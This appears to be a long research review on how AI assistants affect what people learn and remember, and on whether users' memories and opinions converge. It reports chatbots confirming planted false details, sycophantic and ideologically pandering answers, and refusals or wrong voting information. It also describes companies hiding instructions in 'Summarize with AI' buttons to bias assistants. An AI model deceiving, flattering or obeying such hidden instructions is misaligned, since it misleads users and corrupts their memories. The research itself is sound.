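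### Links that few people follow

Showing sources next to a summary may not be enough to make people read further. Melumad and Yun ran an experiment with roughly 800 people, some of whom used a version of ChatGPT that gave web links. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one in four of them clicked on any link, and that the group's knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used standard Google results. Melumad attributes this to people losing the motivation to dig deeper once they have a summary.

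People can also judge an answer by what they already know. *When the source is a bot* compared how people evaluated information from Google and Bing Chat. When using Google, 25 of 30 participants drew on what they knew to judge whether information was plausible. This check depends on a person's own memory. The museum's mill specialist, for example, could question the date 1848 only by remembering when the coal arrived. The check therefore probably becomes weaker as people leave more of the remembering to an assistant.

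Failing to check an assistant's answer does harm only when the answer is wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people make decisions using either web search or a search tool built on a language model. Those using the language model finished faster and liked the experience more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. If many people had asked the same question and received the same wrong answer, they would have made the same bad decision.

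### How much people retain

Not every experiment finds that people learn less from assistants. *Search or Chat?* (2026) compared a search engine with a chatbot as ways of learning about long-debated topics. It found no difference between the two in how far participants expanded their arguments or how critically they reflected on the topic. How strongly people already felt and how humble they were about their own knowledge did seem to matter. People probably bring their own arguments to a debated topic, while those who have never planted a vegetable may have no ideas of their own about how to do it. This could explain part of the contrast with Melumad and Yun.

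Summaries can even improve learning when people receive them along with the original material. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which people watched an instructional video with a generated text summary, a generated mind map or neither. Both aids improved scores on a test straight afterwards. Melumad and Yun's participants, by contrast, used a summary instead of the websites, so they skipped comparing and combining sources, which might have helped them learn.

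Studies in education are more favourable to language models. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate their use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. But people who perform better with a tool may not have learned more. Hamsa Bastani, who studied students' use of generative AI, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* that the technology can make tasks easier while damaging people's ability to learn the skills behind them. *The calculator analogy* also notes that language models are too recent for long-term studies of their effects.

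A test weeks after learning would have to compare participants' answers with one another as well as with the correct answers, because people who remember little may remember different things. If similarity is the number of facts both people recall divided by the number that either recalls, two people who each recall half of what they read will score about 1/3 by chance, but two who each recall a fifth will score only about 1/9. Poor retention could therefore leave an assistant's users with less similar memories than people who had searched the web, unless the users tended to remember the same few facts.

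## Can talking to an assistant change what a person remembers?

People who rely on an assistant may never learn a fact or may forget it. An assistant might also change a memory someone already has. Suppose a woman sees a robbery and asks a chatbot to help her write a statement. If the chatbot mentions the robbers' car when they came on foot, she may later remember a car.

### How a question can plant a memory

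People who receive misleading information after an event tend to remember the event less accurately, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In a classic experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. According to *Visual memory*, a review, people estimated 32 miles per hour on average when the question used the word "contacted" and 41 when it used "smashed". The wording also affected which visual details people reported a week later.

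The effect can come from a source monitoring error, such as mistaking a partner's remark for part of a film. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the leading theory of these errors. A memory has no label stating its origin, so people infer where it came from using its visual detail, what they felt at the time, where and when it seems to have happened, and whether they remember thinking it up. When these clues are weak, people rely on how familiar the detail feels and how easily it comes to mind. The woman who reads about the robbers' car may picture it parked outside the shop. A week later, that mental image resembles her images of things she really saw.

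### Interviews with a chatbot

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could produce this effect. They showed 200 people a silent security recording of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the recording, five of which contained something false. One of those five was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had walked.

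Fifty people answered these questions on an online form. Another fifty answered a scripted chatbot that moved on to the next question after each answer, and fifty answered a chatbot running GPT-4 that commented on their answers. The last fifty skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly everyone took it again a week later.

Chan and colleagues instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to treat the false details as true. When one participant agreed that there was a camera by the car, the chatbot replied that this was correct and that the footage might show the robbers' faces. Another participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match the records, but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported seeing one.

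| Group | False details accepted on the same day, out of 5 | False details accepted a week later, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the same day, people who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted 36.4% of the planted details on average, over three times as many as people who had answered no questions. The chat format alone seems to have mattered little, since the scripted chatbot and the form produced similar results (p = 0.594). Unlike those two, the GPT-4 chatbot also confirmed people's answers. An ordinary assistant could do the same through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with its user. For example, if a user wrongly half-remembers a car and asks about "the car", the assistant may answer as if there had been one.

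The GPT-4 group accepted as many false details after a week as on the first day, so Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories lasted. But the group that had answered no questions accepted almost twice as many as before, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 1.28 details to 0.82. The memory test itself may have caused some of the increase in the second group. It asked everyone whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, for example, and a week later some people may have remembered the tattoo from the test. After a week, the chatbot's interview had raised the chance that a person accepted a given false detail by about 16 percentage points.

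The GPT-4 group also scored about twice as high for confidence in their false memories as the group without questions, 1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. But anyone who accepted a false detail scored at least 1 for it, so the average could be as low as 0.475 only if people who accepted none were counted as 0. Part of the difference therefore comes from the GPT-4 group accepting more false details, rather than being more confident in them.

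It is also unclear how many of these answers were memories. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and the researchers counted anything above the midpoint as a false memory. They had told participants that the chatbot worked for the police, so someone who answered 5 might have trusted the police records without remembering a tattoo.

### Misleading conversations and misleading summaries

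Some of the same researchers then ran an experiment with written information, which is closer to how most people use assistants. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article, then assigned them to one of five groups. One group received nothing more. The other four groups read an honest summary, read a misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a misleading one.

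Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the United Kingdom. The misleading summaries and chatbots mixed false points with true ones. Participants then saw 15 points, five of them false, and said whether each had appeared in the original article. A participant who said yes to a false point they had heard from the chatbot was therefore probably making a source monitoring error.

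People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points, recognised the fewest true ones, and were less confident about the true points than people in the honest groups. The effect of misleading summaries is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the summaries increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

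If conversation is riskier than reading, one reason may be that people have to respond to what a chatbot writes, whereas they can skim past a sentence in a summary. Pictures can also create false memories. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) reports an experiment with 200 people in which those who saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the unedited images again.

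### Mistakes that nobody planted

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, studied mistakes that GPT-4 made on its own. They showed 28 people a confusing 36-second recording of a robbery and, 15 minutes later, asked them to write a witness statement with GPT-4's help. Thirteen used the default version. The other 15 used a version whose instructions, based on guidelines for interviewing witnesses, were to ask open questions such as "What color was the vehicle?" and avoid leading ones such as "Was the vehicle red?"

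An hour later, participants answered 50 factual questions about the recording. The default group got 24.23 right on average and the guided group 24.20. Everyone had used GPT-4, so this comparison can't show whether using it harmed their memories. The test may also have been too hard to reveal a difference between the groups. Someone who guessed yes or no every time would get about 25 right, although participants could also answer "unsure".

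The interviews afterwards are more informative. The default version sometimes added things that had not happened, such as sounds when the recording was silent, and participants noticed these. They were much less certain about invented details that fitted the scene, such as the colour of someone's clothes or the number of people present, and tended to blame their own memory. One participant suspected that GPT-4 had added some details but said, "I just didn't know how to correct it".

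Plausible mistakes about things a person barely noticed are therefore probably the most likely to persist. *Age Differences in False Memories Induced by Misinformation* similarly describes young adults as less prone to false memories when the original detail was striking and they took it in well.

### Forgetting where a detail came from

Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember which ideas and wording came from an AI system. The 184 participants produced 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They thought of half the ideas themselves and pasted the other half from a chatbot. They then added a sentence about each idea, alternating between their own writing and the chatbot's. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the wording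 had come from them alone or with AI support.

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written their own sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, they later credited the idea to themselves more than half the time. Random guessing would have been more accurate, so something must have misled them. The test showed them only the sentence, and many said they had judged by the writing style, so a sentence in their own style made the idea seem like theirs. The same could happen whenever people put an assistant's answer into their own words for a friend or in their notes.

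Participants also had little sense that they were wrong. Their average confidence about the source of these ideas was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when both the idea and the sentence were their own.

Facts that people learn from an assistant are different from ideas that they paste into a form. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested facts. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements, each on a mock page from one of six websites. Three sites had AI-written content and three had human-written content.

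In a surprise test afterwards, participants recognised most of the statements. When they had forgotten the exact site, the researchers estimated that their chance of remembering that a statement came from an AI source was zero, compared with 12% for human sources. Participants hardly ever remembered the exact site, so they may have paid no attention to sources of any kind. People reading for facts can evidently remember a fact but forget its source within one sitting.

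If people forget that a detail came from an assistant, they can't discount it when the assistant turns out to be unreliable. Suppose a man reads an assistant's account of Vatican politics and later learns that it named the wrong pope. He can start to doubt the other details he remembers from that account, but he has no reason to doubt any that he now thinks he read in a newspaper. If he meets someone who got one of these details from the same assistant, he may also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

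However, remembering the source of misinformation may not be enough to prevent its influence. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with a total of 1,223 people. A misleading AI-written article influenced their reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to AI. Warning people in advance reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, while debunking its specific claims did reduce that influence.

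*Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory* (Shao, 2026) found something similar with human interviewers. Participants rated interviewers less favorably if they gave explicit misinformation, but these ratings were unrelated to how accurately participants remembered the story. Someone who remembers that a detail came from an unreliable assistant can discount it, but might not.

### When an assistant improves memory

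Chatbots can also strengthen accurate memories. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested 90 mock witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, a third answered brief questions from a chatbot, a third answered similar questions from a person, and a third answered none. A week later, an interviewer questioned all of them in depth. The chatbot group recalled 56.7 correct details on average, the group that had spoken to a person 52.5, and the group that had no early questions 38.2. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of errors they made.

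Recalling an event soon afterwards helps people remember it, and the chatbot, ChatCharlie, prompted them to do so. It collected their answers without telling them whether they were right. The GPT-4 chatbot in Chan and colleagues' experiment also made people recall a robbery soon after seeing it, but it asked leading questions and confirmed false answers. The contrast suggests that what a chatbot says affects memory much more than the fact that a chatbot is asking the questions.

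Assistants can also help people learn facts about events they did not witness. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a blog post by experts at the University of Washington or in a summary by ChatGPT. Those who read the summary answered more factual questions correctly.

A second experiment, with about 1,900 people, compared ChatGPT's summaries with Wikipedia articles of similar length about the same strike and about student protests that began in 1968. Readers of the summaries again did better. The effect size was 0.48 in both experiments, which is close to medium. The advantage remained when readers knew that AI had written the summary, and also when the researchers gave the summary a conservative or liberal slant, though a slant might still affect readers' opinions.

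The first experiment favoured ChatGPT, because Karell and colleagues gave it the test questions and answers and had it write a summary that would allow readers to answer them. The blog's writers didn't know there would be a test. The second experiment was fairer, because the researchers chose questions that readers could answer from any of the texts. The summaries also had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may explain why people remembered more from them.

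These results don't necessarily conflict with Melumad and Yun's finding that people learn less deeply from summaries than from web search. Their participants could explore several websites, whereas Karell and colleagues' participants each read a single text on each event and answered questions straight away. A clear summary may help people pick up a few facts without helping them understand a subject well.

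### From the laboratory to everyday use

The two experiments with misleading chatbots probably exaggerate the effect of a single ordinary conversation, because their chatbots were designed to give false information. Chan and colleagues put a false detail into one question in five. But participants had only one short conversation, while many people use assistants every day and may see the same mistake repeatedly.

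No participant in these chatbot experiments had a personal stake in the robbery or the article. People may be more resistant to changing memories that matter to them, but personal memories can be distorted too. Chan and colleagues cite a recent experiment without chatbots in which 35% of participants came to report a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall.

Participants also had no other source to consult. Outside the laboratory, someone who hears a strange claim about a Thai election can look it up, and a correct report may replace the false memory. The experiments don't show what happens after more than about a week, when people may have forgotten the false detail or may find its source even harder to recall.

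### Did people's memories become more alike?

None of these experiments measured how alike participants' memories became. The researchers counted what each person got right or wrong and averaged the counts, but averages don't show whether people's answers matched. Two people who each accept two of the five false details about the robbery may accept the same two, which gives a mnemonic similarity score of 1, or two entirely different ones, which gives 0.

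Researchers could calculate the scores from the participants' answers that Chan et al. and Pataranutaporn et al. have published. For the robbery experiment, a researcher would list the planted details each person accepted, then calculate the score for every pair of people in the same group, which is 1,225 pairs for a group of fifty. When neither person in a pair accepted any planted details, the score would be zero divided by zero, so the researcher would have to leave out those pairs and report how many there were.

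Even without doing this, it is possible to estimate what the scores would be by chance. Suppose that every false detail is equally tempting and that each person accepts it with probability *p*, independently of everyone else. Both members of a pair accept a given detail with probability *p*², and at least one of them does with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The expected similarity score is the first divided by the second:

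$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

On the day of the robbery experiment, *p* was 0.364 for the GPT-4 group and 0.108 for the group without questions, so the expected scores were 0.22 and 0.06. A week later, the expected scores were 0.23 and 0.11. The chatbot would have made people's false memories more alike simply by making false memories more common. The real scores could be higher if, for instance, most people accepted the tattoo and hardly anyone accepted the car.

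The same arithmetic applies to accurate memories. Dando and Adam's interviewers looked for 111 details. Witnesses who had answered the chatbot's questions recalled 51% of them correctly, and those who had answered no early questions recalled 34%. Their expected scores are 0.34 and 0.21, respectively. An assistant that helps everyone remember the same event better would therefore make their memories both more accurate and more alike.

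Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that their misleading chatbot reduced the number of true points people recognised, so such a chatbot could have opposite effects on true and false memories. A reanalysis should score the two separately and compare only people who had read the same article, which leaves 12 people, or 66 pairs, for each article in each group. Because each person belongs to many pairs, the pairs are not independent, and a standard significance test would overstate the evidence. A better test would randomly reassign people to groups thousands of times and count how often the difference was at least as large as the observed one.

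This reanalysis could show how readily people take in the same error when they all receive it. It could not show whether an assistant would give them all the same error, because the researchers chose the false details in advance. Zhou and colleagues' witness statements would be more useful for that, since GPT-4 invented details for each person. If several of the 28 statements contained the same invented sound, GPT-4 would have given those witnesses the same error without any experimenter planning it.

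## Do different users and different assistants get the same answers?

An assistant's mistake can enter many people's memories only if many people receive it. Outside the laboratory, two people who ask about the same medieval siege may get different accounts. An assistant words its answers partly at random, it may adapt them to the user, and the two people may be using different companies' assistants.

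### Asking one model twice

A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, picking each at random from the likely continuations. Asking again therefore usually produces different wording, but not necessarily different content. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with open-ended requests, which have many good answers. They had each model answer 100 requests from real chatbot conversations 50 times each.

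The researchers compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two embeddings have a similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

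Much of this gap exists because answers to the same request share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median score was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. However, the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so a shared topic does not explain all of the similarity.

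Counting the ideas themselves is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river. Of the 2,150 metaphors Jiang and colleagues had collected from older models, 90.2% did.

But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the crowdworkers' submissions.

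Models have much less freedom when they answer a question about a date than when they write a metaphor. A model that has learned one wrong date from many texts will probably repeat it to everyone who asks. If it has learned nothing reliable about the date, it may guess differently each time and give its users different wrong dates.

### Asking different companies' models

Jiang and colleagues also compared answers across models and found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Scores at the low end are weak evidence that models give the same answers, because answers with different ideas score about as high. In one more striking match, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

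In another test, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average. All 50 would have come from one model if every model had an entirely distinct style, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The models therefore resemble one another but are far from interchangeable.

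Companies publish too little about how they train their models for anyone to be sure why the answers are similar. One likely reason is that the models learned from much of the same text. Developers have relied heavily on Wikipedia, for example (Verfassungsblog, 2025). If Wikipedia gave the wrong year for a siege, models from several companies might learn the same wrong year.

Another likely reason is preference training, in which a company uses people's judgements of answers to improve a model. Typically, the company trains a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of a large set of answers, and found that reward models' scores matched the ratings less well when raters disagreed or thought several answers were about equally good.

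Suppose half of all people prefer the river metaphor and half prefer the thief. Training an assistant with a reward model that scores the river slightly higher could make it write about rivers nearly every time. Companies that collect similar judgements could train the same habit into their assistants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which models trained this way gave less varied answers.

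Models also learn from text generated by other models. Developers may use such text deliberately, or collect it from the web without knowing its source. Jiang and colleagues suggest this could explain why different companies' models are similar, but they did not test it.

### When two models are both wrong

If two assistants agree because both are right, their users come to share a fact. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face.

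| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Pairs choosing the same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer, similar size or the same architecture. But on Helm, having the same developer raised the rate of agreement by only about two percentage points, and accuracy mattered much more. According to the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different developers would agree on wrong answers 60% of the time, compared with 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate.

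Someone who uses two of the best assistants to check one another may therefore catch fewer errors than they expect. In the study's most extreme example, two older models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

Better models make fewer mistakes, so they can share fewer wrong answers even if they agree on more of their joint mistakes. If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, they can both be wrong on at most 30%. If they give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they share a wrong answer on at most 18% of all questions. For two models that are 90% accurate and agree on 74% of their joint mistakes, the maximum is 7.4%.

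The mistakes that accurate models still make may also coincide because the questions are misleading. Some may not be mistakes. If a leaderboard's official answer is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as agreeing on an error.

### How much agreement should we expect?

To say that models agree too much, one has to know how much they would agree if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this depends on assumptions that researchers have to choose. The simplest assumption is that a model's chance of being right is the same on every question. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, they should then both be right or both be wrong with probability

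$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose two models take a test of 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Each has a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 10% chance of getting a hard one right, and neither influences the other. Both models score 50% overall, so the formula predicts that they will be right or wrong together on half of the 200 questions, but they actually do so on 82%.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right |
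|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 100 hard questions | 1 | 81 | 18 |
| All 200 questions | 82 | 82 | 36 |
| Prediction from overall accuracy | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The models agree 64 more times than expected from their overall scores because the same questions are hard for both. A researcher who knew only those scores might mistakenly conclude that one model had copied the other.

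Kim and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, but they assumed that models were equally likely to choose each wrong option. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and each model chooses one of them in 75% of its mistakes and the other two in 12.5% each. Two independent models that both get the question wrong will then choose the same option about 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²). Kim and colleagues found almost exactly this rate on Helm.

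Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers, in the same way that an examiner might infer that a question was hard because even good students missed it. The chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. The researchers applied this to every answer option, so the method also allowed for tempting wrong options. They then measured how far models still agreed beyond what ability and difficulty predicted.

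On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected. Some excess agreement remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models fell into groups that seemed to reflect their developer and model family rather than the subjects they were good at.

The Helm result doesn't prove that the models are independent, however. Jo and colleagues also ran the analysis on OpenAI's models alone and found little excess agreement, even though these models probably have much in common. The excess appeared only when they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample has learned the same false date from Wikipedia, the method will classify the question about that date as hard, and the shared source won't show up as excess agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement in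 this way.

Their objection is about why models agree, and it doesn't change the raw agreement rates. Someone who gets the same wrong date from two assistants is misled whether the assistants learned it from one article or both made the same tempting guess. But the reason matters for deciding how much of the error to blame on assistants. If a wrong answer tempts everyone, many people would have believed it anyway, as with the colour of C-3PO.

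### One history in several languages

People in different countries often learn different accounts of the same event. Whether assistants reduce these differences depends partly on whether they give the same account in every language. In a 2025 conference poster, *Synchronization of Collective Historical Memories across Space and Time in Large Language Models*, Chen, Tai and colleagues asked three models about five historical events in seven languages. The models' accounts were more consistent across languages than people's. The models were also more consistent about remote events than recent ones, perhaps because writers have had longer to settle on a standard version.

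We should expect a model's accounts to vary less than people's, because a single model learned from text in all seven languages, while speakers of those languages mostly grew up in different countries and went to different schools. If those speakers now consult the same model, they will receive accounts that differ less than their own memories do.

Five events are too few to show that this holds for history in general. Disputed events may be an exception, as the invention of the radio was in Guey and colleagues' study. *Preserving Historical Truth* tested several medium-sized models on 500 contested events from 45 countries, asking about each in 11 ways. How often the models distorted or omitted established facts varied with the model, the country and the way of asking.

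### Answers that depend on the user

People who ask the same assistant about the same thing in the same language still word their questions differently. Small differences may not matter much, since Jiang and colleagues found that models sometimes repeated whole phrases even when a request was paraphrased. Larger changes can make answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tested various instructions, including telling models that they were poets known for startling imagery. Among answers with a clear main idea, the share giving the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% across twelve topics under the most effective instructions. However, few people who ask about a siege will request a startling answer.

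Assistants can also adapt to what they have stored about a user. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes an analysis of 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. These memories covered users' goals and beliefs as well as facts about them.

Researchers at Penn State and MIT had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. Chatbots that had information about a user were more likely to agree with that person and to mirror their political views. CJR reports that the chatbots also aligned a news update with the user's perspective. Two people with different politics could therefore get different accounts of the same event.

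Stored memory can also make answers more alike. According to CJR, Microsoft found 31 companies that had tried to hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If this worked, everyone who clicked the same button would get answers with the same bias in later conversations.

An assistant can work out a user's politics without stored memories. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok presented different facts to users on the left and right. They had another language model play five characters, ranging from an anti-establishment progressive to a right-wing populist. Each character discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, without stating its ideology. The researchers repeated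 every combination of character and tone 100 times.

The chatbots recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different confidence in the same facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, they moved towards the character's initial view. *AI Pandering* reports that the effect appeared quickly and was strongest with the most extreme characters.

The 60% to 90% figure probably overstates how much chatbots change their account of the facts to suit ordinary users. The researchers told the characters to keep arguing until they had persuaded the chatbot or given up, which most people who look something up don't do. Some of the characters were also right, such as the mainstream liberal who believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, and a chatbot can agree with that because the evidence supports it. The differences in confidence about identical facts are better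 evidence of pandering, because the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on who is asking.

An assistant that adapts to users' ideology would give different answers to different political camps but could give more similar answers within each one. Suppose two users on the left are told facts 1 and 2 about an election, and two on the right are told facts 1 and 3. The similarity score is 1 for each pair within a camp and 1/3 for each pair across camps. The average over all six pairs is 0.56, which would look like moderate agreement even though the camps received different accounts. Whether sycophancy also drives users' beliefs apart is a separate question.

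### Different errors about how to vote

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In a sample of October answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or factually wrong, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* by the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) found a similar rate of 12% for general election questions in English.

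The average combines very different results from different companies. According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers to these questions contained outdated or false information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The nonprofit released these interim figures before its full methodology.

These rates limit how many errors the assistants could have shared. If Claude and ChatGPT answered the same questions, at least 70% of Claude's errors were ones ChatGPT did not make, even if Claude repeated every one of ChatGPT's mistakes. This is compatible with what Kim and colleagues found. They measured how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which can be high even if one model is wrong much more often than the other.

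Errors about voting rules may differ unusually widely. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary between states and even between precincts, and change from one election to the next. Assistants therefore have to find current information on the web, and they don't all use the same sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models read about that year's Senate races and found that Grok favoured the *New York Times* while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

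Whether users got an answer also depended on the language they asked in. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer from the services, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

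## Do users' beliefs and opinions move closer together?

To find out whether assistants make opinions more alike, researchers have to measure the spread of opinions as well as the average. For example, if an assistant gives a liberal and a conservative the same sympathetic account of a strike, both may come to think better of strikers and still disagree with each other as much as before.

### Moving together and moving closer

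Three people rate their support for a policy from 1 to 7, giving it 2, 4 and 6, and then talk to an assistant. The table lists some possible results. The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their average.

| What happens | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Everyone moves up one point | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 1.6 |
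| Everyone moves halfway towards 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.8 |
| The two extremes move inwards | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| The two extremes move outwards | 1, 4, 7 | 4 | 2.4 |

If a group's average rating is 4, it rises to 5 whether everyone moves up one point or everyone moves halfway towards 6, but the spread halves only in the second case. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, defines opinion homogenisation as a fall in variance, the square of the standard deviation. The same definition works for people.

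More generally, if an assistant adds the same amount $c$ to everyone's rating $x$, the new rating is $x + c$ and the spread stays the same. If it moves everyone a fraction $k$ of the way towards a position $m$, the new rating is

$$x' = (1-k)x + km$$

and the standard deviation shrinks to $1-k$ times what it was. An experiment that measures only the average can't tell these cases apart.

The ends of the scale can also make opinions appear to converge. If the people who now give 3, 5 and 7 all become one point more favourable again, their ratings will be 4, 6 and 7, because the scale stops at 7. The measured spread will shrink even though their opinions have moved by equal amounts.

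### Decisions after talking to a sycophantic assistant

Sycophancy might make people differ more, by encouraging cautious people to be more cautious and bold people bolder. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decision problems that economists commonly study. For example, participants chose how much money to send to a stranger, divided savings between a bank account and a share fund, or estimated someone's tax bill.

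Each participant faced ten of the problems. After reading each one, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. They then either decided immediately or first discussed the problem for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The researchers randomly assigned who would chat about which problem, and measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

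The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when that consideration supported the user's leaning. A second version, instructed to help people feel confident about their leaning, was even more sycophantic. The choices and gaps in the table are in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
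|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning towards a higher choice | – | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among people leaning towards a lower choice | – | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, or 0.22 standard deviations. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems, but only ten of these reductions were at least marginally significant. In one problem, which asked what people would pay for coffee, the gap widened by a marginally significant amount.

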